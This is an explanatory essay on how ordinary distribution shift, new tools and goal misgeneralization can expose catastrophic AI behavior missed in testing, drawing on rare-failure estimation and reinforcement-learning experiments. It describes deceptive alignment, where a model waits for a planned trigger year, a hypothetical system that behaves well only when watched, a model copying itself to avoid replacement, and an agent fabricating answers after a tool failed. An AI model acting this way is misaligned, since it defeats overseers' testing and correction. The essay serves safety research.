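# Ordinary distribution shift as an unplanned trigger for catastrophic AI behavior

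## Failures too rare to test for, and why the choice of inputs matters

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers train or test a machine-learning system and the inputs it receives later. A program that reads X-rays well at one hospital may read them badly at another that uses a different scanner. A more powerful AI system that did no harm on any input its developers tried might do catastrophic harm on a kind of input they never tried. Most discussion of this danger concerns deception, in which a system behaves well until it recognizes a signal it chose in advance. But inputs also change without anyone intending it, such as when a developer connects the system to new tools, the system gains new capabilities, or the world around it changes. An *unplanned shift* is a change of this kind that exposes bad behavior no one planned, including the model.

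### The quantity to estimate

Much of the precise work on rare failures comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that tries to predict the behavior of neural networks from their structure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* introduces the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant, M, which receives a project description x and proposes an action M(x). Its developers want it never to propose anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable, but not catastrophic in this sense.

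Two more pieces complete the setup. The *input distribution* D consists of the probabilities with which different inputs reach the model, in a test or in use. The *catastrophe detector* C is a procedure that marks an output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The quantity of interest is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D,

or in words, the chance that the detector flags the model's output on a random input from D. *Low probability estimation* is the task of estimating this number when the event is too rare to appear in random samples.

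Having a reliable detector is a large assumption. By default, ARC pictures the detector as a weaker, trusted AI system with extra time to examine each proposed action, and concedes that it might miss harmful actions proposed by a much more capable M. ARC also assumes that running the detector on every output after release would cost too much, since otherwise developers could block whatever it flagged. Even with a perfect detector, developers would still have to decide which inputs D should contain.

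### What a clean test record proves

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw inputs from D, run the model on each and count the failures. Suppose a developer tests 100,000 inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 in 100,000 for n = 100,000. Medicine has long used the shortcut 3/n for this limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

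The true failure rate may be anywhere below this limit. A model that fails on one input in a million would pass the 100,000-run test about nine times in ten, but would fail about a thousand times over a billion queries of the same kind.

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than 100,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to them. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, that shows only that its rate of harmful outputs is below 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. The same result on the largest suite in that review, which has 2,100 prompts, lowers the upper bound to one in 701. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time.

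Ten times the computing power lowers the ceiling on the failure rate only tenfold. A ceiling of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), so even a test that large could not rule out a few failures a day.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the formula as assuming independent trials from the operating distribution. A thousand rewordings of one question are not independent, so they do not count as a thousand tests. The assumption that trials come from the operating distribution matters more here. If the developer drew the 100,000 inputs from D and users supply something different, the ceiling of 3 in 100,000 still applies, but only to D.

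### Looking beyond random samples

*Adversarial training* means searching for inputs on which a model behaves badly and training it on them. The searchers, called a "red team", may include other AI systems as well as people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this as two opposing optimizations, one adjusting the input distribution D to make catastrophe as likely as possible and the other adjusting the model M to make it as unlikely as possible. A directed search can find failures that random sampling would almost never find, but ARC names several gaps. Users may explore inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search with more resources than the red team had, and an intelligent system may behave well on purpose when it suspects that it is in training. The first of these gaps involves no hostile intent on anyone's part.

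*Importance sampling* means drawing samples from a distribution that makes the rare event common, then reweighting them to recover its original probability. Suppose failures occur on one input in a million under D, and testers find another distribution under which those same inputs are 10,000 times as frequent. Ten thousand draws from the new distribution will produce about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is one in a million. The same number of draws from D would probably have contained no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the method on transformers of one to four layers, using a single chosen output word or word fragment as a stand-in for the catastrophe, in cases with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. But testers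 have to find some failing inputs first, so the method doesn't help if a model fails only on an input that nobody can construct, such as the solution to a hard cryptographic puzzle.

*Mechanistic estimation* aims to avoid that obstacle by deducing the probability from the model's weights and structure, without assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. In a simple example from ARC, an analysis of the detector shows that it flags an output only when three properties are all present, and each property occurs once in a million inputs. If the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10^18, which is too small to estimate with any feasible number of samples. Treating quantities as unrelated until a reason to relate them is found is called the *presumption of independence*, and much of the difficulty lies in finding those reasons inside a real network. The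 approach is still young, and ARC's early version performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a later method that beats random sampling on simple networks whose weights are still random. ARC has yet to extend this method to trained networks.

### A correct estimate for the wrong inputs

Each of these methods estimates the probability of failure under a particular input distribution D. Let D′ be the distribution of inputs the model meets in use. A given model fails on a fixed set of inputs, to which D and D′ assign different probabilities. If that set has a probability of one in a trillion under D and one in a hundred under D′, an estimate of one in a trillion is correct for D but understates the probability of failure in use by a factor of ten billion. The input-distribution objection is that a correct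 estimate for D gives little information about a different D′.

How much a failure rate estimated on D tells us about the rate under D′ depends on the size of the shift. By the reweighting rule from importance sampling, if no input is more than k times as likely under D′ as under D, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. A very low estimate on D therefore still implies a low rate under D′ when k is modest. But language model prompts are so long and varied that nobody can guarantee a modest k. For example, a new tool may fill the model's input with material that had almost no chance of appearing in the test. If an input has zero probability under D, an estimate on D cannot reflect how the model handles it.

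ARC raises the objection against its own program, acknowledging that estimates on a fixed distribution "might be highly uninformative" about the chance of catastrophe in practice. It adds that adversarial training has the same problem, since red teams also want to find the failures that will actually occur.

Recent work has mostly improved the estimates and taken D as given. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps Wu and Hilton's setting, in which researchers specify the input distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measures how often models consume extreme amounts of resources under a reference distribution of prompts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when testers may stop, based on a running upper bound on the probability of any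 failure they have not yet seen. In its basic form, the rule requires every input to be drawn independently from one distribution. A developer who expects D′ to look like D can use these advances, but they do not help much in predicting D′. There is also some evidence that modest changes matter, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that language models' outputs are sensitive even to small changes in the input.

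The best-known illustration is of a planned failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on ARC's research, describes a model that works out the current year whenever it receives an input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles, without its developers knowing. It behaves exactly as they want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then it does something completely different. This is a case of *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with other aims behaves well in training in order to pursue those aims later. The year 2032 is its *planned trigger*, the condition it has chosen as its signal to stop behaving well. A test on today's documents would find a failure rate near zero, which would be accurate for those documents.

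Testers could try changing the dates on the articles, but an intelligent model might detect the inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested. Hilton suggested randomizing whatever the testers cannot know, such as the name of the president in 2032. The resulting distribution may include a convincing version of that year, even if nobody can identify it, and an estimate over the whole distribution could then reflect the danger. A listener asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training faces the same issue, because someone has to come up with plausible situations there too, but he was not sure that this was a very good answer.

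### Why tiny probabilities matter, with or without deception

Wu and Hilton offer three reasons to care about probabilities this small, which ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* sets out in brief.

One problem is that a model may process far more inputs in deployment than in training. If a behavior is unacceptable even once, ordinary training cannot be relied on to make it rare enough. The failure can appear without any distribution shift, because drawing more inputs from the same distribution D is enough to produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely individual queries were to produce a bad behavior and found that the highest such probability grows predictably with the number of queries. The paper used this pattern to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries it had tested. Its method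 extrapolates to more queries, but not to new kinds of query.

Another reason is that distribution shift can make something extremely rare in training become common in deployment. ARC mentions two ways this can happen. An adversary may choose the input, or the model may have a *misgeneralized goal*. Such a goal fits the training data but differs from the intended one, and the model pursues it competently in new conditions.

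The remaining reason is deceptive alignment, which ARC calls "a special case of distributional shift". A deceptive model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment, so the relevant shift is between those two settings. ARC proposes building a distribution wide enough to give nonzero probability to any input that might arrive in deployment, then estimating whether the model would ever behave catastrophically on that distribution.

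Distribution shift can cause a model with a misgeneralized goal to fail even if the model has no hidden plan and isn't waiting for a signal. It may have behaved well in testing because its goal and the intended one led to the same actions there. This kind of model and the 2032 model could produce identical test records, and both could fail when the inputs change, but only the 2032 model internally anticipates the change.

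That difference raises two questions. The first is whether an unplanned shift can lead to catastrophe rather than ordinary malfunction. ARC gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that catastrophic actions are highly complex, so AI systems cannot stumble into them at random. But a system that competently pursues the wrong goal is not acting at random, so the argument may not apply to it. The second question is whether mechanistic estimation handles unplanned shifts better than planned triggers. A deceptive system can pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to include in any D, whereas an accidental change has not been selected to evade them. But a system that is waiting for 2032 must have some test for the date in its weights, where an analysis might find it, while a system that has planned nothing may contain no information about which change is coming.

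## How new tools, new capabilities and a changed world alter what a model faces

Developers may estimate how often detector C will flag model M's outputs on inputs from a distribution D. Several kinds of change can make that estimate out of date. Users may start sending different requests, so that D no longer describes them. A developer may connect the model to a new tool, which changes what it can observe and do. Further training may turn M into a different model. The world may also change, so that an output that C correctly passed as harmless now causes harm. People call all of these changes distribution shift, but each makes a different part of the estimate out of date.

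The same vagueness affects research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often call a method robust to distribution shift after testing it under only a few changes. In the paper's benchmark review and small experiments, methods ranked differently depending on which part of the system changed, and none did best under every change.

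### Which part of the estimate goes stale

| What changes | Example | Stale part | Nearest standard term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | An assistant built for engineers attracts students | D | Covariate shift |
| The tools | The assistant gains access to email | The system around M, and usually D as well | Often both terms at once |
| The model | The developer trains it further or adds planning software | M | Neither |
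| The world | A town grows up below a dam that the assistant helps to run | C | Concept shift |

The standard terms come from systems that predict a label y from an input x. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes *covariate shift* as a change in P(x), the probabilities of different inputs, and *concept shift* as a change in P(y|x), the probabilities of the labels given the input. To apply them to catastrophes, we can take y to be the set of outputs that would do catastrophic harm in response to x.

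When only the mix of inputs changes, M and C treat each input exactly as before, but the estimate gives the inputs the wrong weights. There is no sharp line at which this becomes a problem. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes an image classifier that loses about 13% of its accuracy when the pictures' brightness changes, yet still gets more than 80% of them right. It is unclear whether those pictures count as outside the original distribution.

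A new tool can change both what a model is able to affect and what input it receives. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* separates a system's capabilities and tendencies from its "available affordances", the resources and opportunities it currently has for affecting the world. Email access expands an assistant's affordances without altering its weights. It also fills the assistant's input with other people's messages, and text that used to be a draft now reaches a recipient. Apollo Research recommends that auditors examine any proposal to change a system's affordances. Adding a tool that a task does not require can also change which tool an agent picks for the same request, an effect that *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calls distraction.

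Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use tools for map searches and calculations until its performance was almost perfect, and then changed the tools. When they kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid its use, the accuracy of a version trained on demonstrations fell by about 50 percentage points. It fell by 45 points when a tool returned an instruction to use a different tool instead. When an essential tool broke down and had no substitute, this version reported that it could not finish the task in only 0.2% of cases. A version trained by reinforcement learning often detected the breakdown but made up an answer anyway. These are ordinary malfunctions in a model far weaker than today's best, and adding disrupted examples to the training data repaired most of them. Still, the results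 show that a model can perform almost perfectly with one set of tools and very poorly when those tools change.

Putting a language model in a *scaffold*, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands, can count as a change to the model itself even if its weights stay the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model in a scaffold has different inputs, possible actions, interactions with the environment and internal processing than the same model answering questions. A safety questionnaire might ask a model outright whether it would copy itself to avoid being replaced. In deployment, the model might learn of its replacement from one line in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, but their argument gives developers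 a reason to treat the scaffolded system as a new M.

One way to detect a change in M is to hold the inputs fixed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes giving two successive versions of a system the same requests and measuring how often they differ in the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or authorizing an action. This measure does not capture changes in the content of an answer or differences that appear only on requests outside the fixed set. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers re-test the affected parts of a system after any material change in its training, architecture, tools or form of release.

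Changes in the world are harder to notice because the inputs and outputs may look the same as before. Suppose an assistant recommends releasing water from a reservoir at a certain rate, and C correctly passes the recommendation. Years later, releasing water at the same rate would flood a new town. Safety requirements also shift with regulation, organizations' rules and new threats, as *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes.

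A related problem is that an action can suit one task and do damage in another. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent that had built a tool for synchronizing whole directories. When its next task was to copy a single file, it chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other configuration file in a live system. ARC allows for such cases by noting that C may need to see the input as well as the output. Seeing the input would help with the copied file, because the two tasks have different instructions, but it would not help with the dam if nothing in the input mentioned the town.

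### A rare condition becomes common

Suppose an AI agent does clerical work for large banks, where a bad enough series of payments could cause large-scale harm. A model's *failure condition* A is the set of circumstances in which it would behave catastrophically at a substantial rate. Here, A is "the agent is authorized to make payments". We can treat the agent's permissions as part of its input, so changing them changes the input distribution D.

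Under D, the agent holds payment authority in 1 case in 10 million. The *conditional failure rate*, the probability of catastrophic behavior given that A holds, is 0.2. If the agent never fails without payment authority, then

Pr(failure) = Pr(A) × Pr(failure given A) = 1/10,000,000 × 0.2,

which is 2 in 100 million. A test on 100,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including a single case with payment authority, and a 0.2% chance of including a failure.

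The vendor then launches a payments product, and the agent now has payment authority in 30% of cases. The failure probability rises to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, three million times what it was, although the model's weights have not changed.

The conditional failure rate is a property of the model that developers can change by training. How often A occurs depends on the world outside the model, including the vendor's product decisions. If the conditional failure rate stays fixed and failures outside A are negligible, the failure probability rises by the same factor as the frequency of A.

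An overall estimate on D gives only the product of the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish this agent from one that fails in 2 cases in 100 million whether or not it holds payment authority. The launch would not change the second agent's failure probability, so only the first is dangerous to connect to a payment system.

Testers who thought to give the agents payment authority could probably tell the dangerous one from the safe one in 20 trials, because the dangerous agent would have about a 99% chance of failing at least once. Thinking of payment authority before launch is the hard part, which is one reason to build wider input distributions.

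### Where the rule breaks down

The mix of cases within A may change, as well as their total number. Suppose that under D, three quarters of the cases with payment authority involve a familiar recipient, and the agent fails in 10% of them. The rest involve an unfamiliar recipient, and it fails in 50% of those, so the conditional failure rate is 0.2. If the new customers reverse these proportions, the conditional failure rate rises to 0.4 and the overall failure probability to 0.12, even though the agent treats each kind of recipient exactly as before. The conditional failure rate therefore depends on the mix of cases within A as well as on the model.

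This assumption of a fixed mix has a counterpart in statistics. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines *prior probability shift* as a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In the payment example, the two classes are "A holds" and "A does not hold".

Old test results may also contain too little information about A. A developer who knew A's new frequency could reweight the old results, counting each case with payment authority three million times. But a test of 100,000 inputs would probably contain no such case, and the reweighted estimate would then be zero. If it contained one such case and the model failed it, the estimate would be three million divided by 100,000, or 30, which is impossible for a probability. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that reweighting can produce such high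 variance even when the old data could in principle contain every new input.

If A had zero probability under D, no amount of reweighting would reveal it. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result for classifiers. If the measure of error is always positive and the new conditions include cases that could not occur in the old data, the reweighted error is lower than the true error. A little data from the new conditions can help a lot. In one of the paper's toy problems, the training data covered only two of four regions, and ordinary reweighting failed completely. A corrected method succeeded with one labeled example from each region.

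*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, emphasizes that without such data, a developer has to assume some connection between the old conditions and the new ones. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that the way models generalize has repeatedly surprised researchers, so intuition is a poor substitute for data.

### Shifts that a model causes

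In the payment example, the vendor caused the shift. A model can also change its own inputs, which Krueger and colleagues call *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing some of the crashes it predicts, which is desirable. Snowy roads also change the data for a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced, because winter would have come anyway. A news recommender can cause a less desirable shift by promoting inflammatory articles that drive away moderate readers and keep those with extreme views. This change in readership is a covariate shift. The articles may also strengthen the remaining readers' interest in similar material, which is a concept shift. The recommender's measured accuracy can improve because its audience has become easier to predict.

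The researchers tested whether learning algorithms would exploit such effects when nobody intended them to. In one task, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. Zero was the best guess for both, but a high guess for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost always produced the intended guesses. The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners in a group with copies of the best. With large groups, the learners often made worse predictions at one step, which made later predictions easier. The selection process favored learners that happened to change their own future inputs, even though no learner had planned to.

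In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The researchers built the feedback effects into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify them, but not how strong they are in real services. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the feedback.

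*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies similar loops. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution that developers encounter after deploying a model with parameters θ. Developers cannot fully measure D(θ) before release, and retraining the model to reduce failures may change it again. The banks' agent could start such a loop by behaving well on routine work, because a good record gives banks a reason to grant it payment authority. Its success outside A could therefore make A more common.

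For agents, the loop can also operate within a single task. Lv and colleagues point out that each reply from a tool enters the history that guides the agent's later decisions, so one early mistake can lead to others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that information in an agent's long-term memory can become outdated. The inputs an agent meets late in a long task depend on what it did earlier, so testers cannot simply list them in advance.

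### Is every catastrophe after clean testing a distribution shift?

In *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Dewey is particularly concerned about "high-level" distribution shifts, which change the broader situation but leave the basic structure of a domain intact, so the model remains competent. For example, a model might begin committing fraud once it can get away with it, or continue to maximize a company's growth during a national emergency. A commenter named Richard objected that on Dewey's definition, any catastrophic misbehavior is a distribution shift, because the agent caused no catastrophes in training. He compared this to saying that humans are dangerous because they moved away from where they evolved. Humans do cause most of their harm elsewhere, but their cognition drives it.

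The claim is not quite true by definition, because a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur in heavy use, even if D never changes. The detector may also have missed a catastrophe during testing. Sometimes the model itself has changed. Richard described a model that grows more intelligent during training, in an unchanged environment, until it realizes that it could turn on its developers. Dewey replied that there is no clear reason to expect a later version to behave as an earlier one did. That is a good reason to test the new version, but if the situations stay the same, M is out of date and D is not.

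For other failures, the objection has more force. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows why with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition can be anything that holds throughout training but not at deployment, so training on safe responses is equally training on saferous ones. After any catastrophe, an investigator can find some feature of the situation that was absent from the tests, even if it is only the date, and call its appearance a distribution shift. The failure condition can be abused in the same way. If A means "the inputs on which this model fails", the conditional failure rate is always 1, so the formula is true of every model but explains nothing.

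An informative claim of distribution shift defines A without mentioning failure, identifies which part of the estimate changed, and indicates roughly how common A was before and after. "The agent fails because it now holds payment authority" meets this standard. It predicts that the failures will stop if the banks withdraw that authority, and that cases without it will remain safe. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, whereas "Conditions differed from the tests" makes no such predictions.

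Developers can state the conditions of use before release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that these conditions are part of an evaluation's claim, rather than a qualification to add later. It draws on automated driving, where an *operational design domain* specifies the places, weather, roads and traffic in which a vehicle is designed to work. Extending a safety claim beyond that domain requires further evidence.

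Richard's point about cognition still stands. If the banks' agent had a conditional failure rate of one in a billion, the same launch would produce a failure probability of only 3 in 10 billion. The launch explains the timing of the failures, but not why the agent misuses its payment authority. One possible reason is a misgeneralized goal.

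## Wrong goals that look right in training

Suppose the developers of the banks' agent trained it to prepare payments from invoices that a clerk had already checked. They wanted it to pay only what a bank owed, but it learned to pay every invoice it received. Both goals led to the same payments in training because the checked invoices were all genuine. If a bank then lets the agent handle unchecked invoices, it may pay the fraudulent ones as quickly and accurately as it paid the genuine ones.

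Researchers call the competent pursuit of such a goal *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated it experimentally, in agents that play simple video games. That paper took the term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and included a language model among its examples.

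### Skilled behavior with the wrong aim

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. The order changed between episodes, but an expert bot always visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow that bot. When the researchers then flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past every obstacle and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them.

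The flipped view destroyed the agent's competence, but the misleading bot did much more harm because the agent remained competent and used its skill to follow the bot. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bot ended far below zero.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only in terms of behavior. A model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it perform the task well. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other one. The model need not represent that other goal internally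 or desire anything.

A wrongly specified reward is a different fault. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles because spinning earned a high reward. The developers had rewarded the wrong behavior and could see the result during training. A better reward would have fixed the boat's behavior. It would not have helped the sphere agent, because that agent's rewards were correct throughout training but fit more than one goal.

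Deceptive alignment differs in another way, which *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates with two imaginary gardening systems. Both owners want naturalistic gardens of native plants. One system has come to value symmetry and bright colors, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and openly explains why. The other accurately understands its owner's wishes but aims to save computing power, and plain grass is easiest to monitor. It plants native flowers before each visit and lets the grass return afterward.

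Young measures the difference by asking how much someone who already knew a system's goal would learn about its behavior by finding out whether anyone was watching. They would learn almost nothing about the tulip planter but a great deal about the grass grower. Developers can rarely apply this measure directly, because they don't know the system's goal or how it behaves when nobody is watching. An owner who visits occasionally might not be able to tell which kind of system is in charge.

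### Why the training data leave the goal open

Training adjusts a network's parameters until it scores well on the training data. If two sets of parameters score equally well there but lead to different actions in other situations, which set training produces depends on the network's *inductive biases* (its built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others) and on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

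Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent will break down when its environment changes. There must also be a proxy, an alternative goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real problem demands varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting both conditions does not guarantee that a model will learn the proxy.

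A proxy has an advantage if it is easier to recognize than the intended goal or if it provides feedback more often. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They found a similar effect in their game *Keys and Chests*, where an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect them all. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

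An agent can also learn the proxy first and the intended goal later. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent searching for cheese that appeared in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could. Only in a third phase did it go straight to the cheese. A developer who stopped training during the second phase would have had an agent that was good at reaching the corner but did not reliably seek the cheese.

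### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right in training. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the hazards as competently as before.

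An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin and used that as a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50%. Even this difference of 3.63 percentage points might have nothing to do with the coin, since the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava.

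Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, moving the coin in a different share of the training levels for each. They counted a goal failure when an agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and counted deaths and stuck agents separately as failures of skill. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the rate of goal failures, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2%, the agents had only a small incentive to seek the coin. If *CoinRun*'s baseline is a guide, an agent that ignored the moved coins would have hit more than half of them by accident and lost less than 1% of its reward.

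Other proxies were harder to train away. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the top-right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese in every training maze, which may be why varying the cheese's position helped less than moving the coins did.

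These researchers created the shift themselves, but in another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent created it. Monster Gridworld rewards an agent for collecting apples and penalizes it for colliding with monsters. Picking up a shield brings no reward, but a shielded agent destroys any monster that hits it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It typically destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. By destroying the monsters, the agent trained on 25 steps created the conditions that exposed its fault, much as the banks' agent might be given payment authority because of its good record.

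In the language-model case, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, without retraining it. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the computer asked the user for unknown values and then evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions were to provide the value once all variables were known.

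Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering. Gopher's behavior could be described more simply as a habit of opening with a question, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two descriptions. The CoinRun agent more plausibly had a goal, because it reached the end of unfamiliar levels by adapting its route to the obstacles.

### When a goal is more than a description

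Any behavior fits some goal if the goal can be strange enough. Attributing a goal to a system is informative when it predicts what the system will do in situations other than those used to infer the goal.

Langosco and colleagues turn this idea into a comparison between two kinds of explanation. One treats the system as an agent and considers how likely its actions would be if it were pursuing each of many possible reward functions. The other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule and considers how likely the same actions would be under each of many rules. If τ is the sequence of situations and actions, the test for goal misgeneralization is that the system earns little reward in the new conditions and that, on average,

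p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The researchers computed these quantities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they relied on further experiments, because the agent's proxy could have been either moving right or moving toward the tall wall at the end of the level. The results favored moving right. They also found that different parts of the network had learned different proxies. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward assigned high value to a location.

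In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) give better evidence that a learned goal can predict behavior. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in small mazes. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two in sequence. Each training maze contained only one object, so training did not teach the agents how to choose between two. They then tested every agent in mazes containing each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

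The agents chose consistently enough that a single score for each object summarized an agent's choices well. In this model, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds must also prefer crosses to diamonds. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

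The agents' preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents continued to value the shape or color of their first target after training on a second target that didn't have it. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. An agent's behavior in new conditions can therefore depend on an early stage of training that its final tests do not reflect.

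These were small networks in mazes. A consistent ranking also does not show that a network plans ahead, since separate attractions to crosses and to the color red could produce the same scores. The ranking is still useful for estimating failure rates because it predicts choices in mazes the agent has never entered.

### How many separating cases training needs

In CoinRun, 2% of levels were enough to change the agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how rare such cases can be before they stop affecting training. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

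Scores run from 0 to 1. A level is *separating* if some behavior that is perfect for the proxy scores more than a fixed amount g below the best possible on the true goal. In all other levels, any behavior that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are separating. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

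Standard training maximizes the average score on a fixed distribution of levels. With finite effort, it may produce any behavior whose average score is within a margin ε of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, one of these behaviors pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and its true score there is more than βg below the best possible.

This behavior loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin. For example, if one training level in 1,000 is separating and training comes within 0.01 of the best score, pursuing the corner everywhere would count as a success because it loses at most 0.001 on average. If 90% of deployment levels are separating and the proxy loses more than half the available score on each, the average loss in deployment exceeds 0.45.

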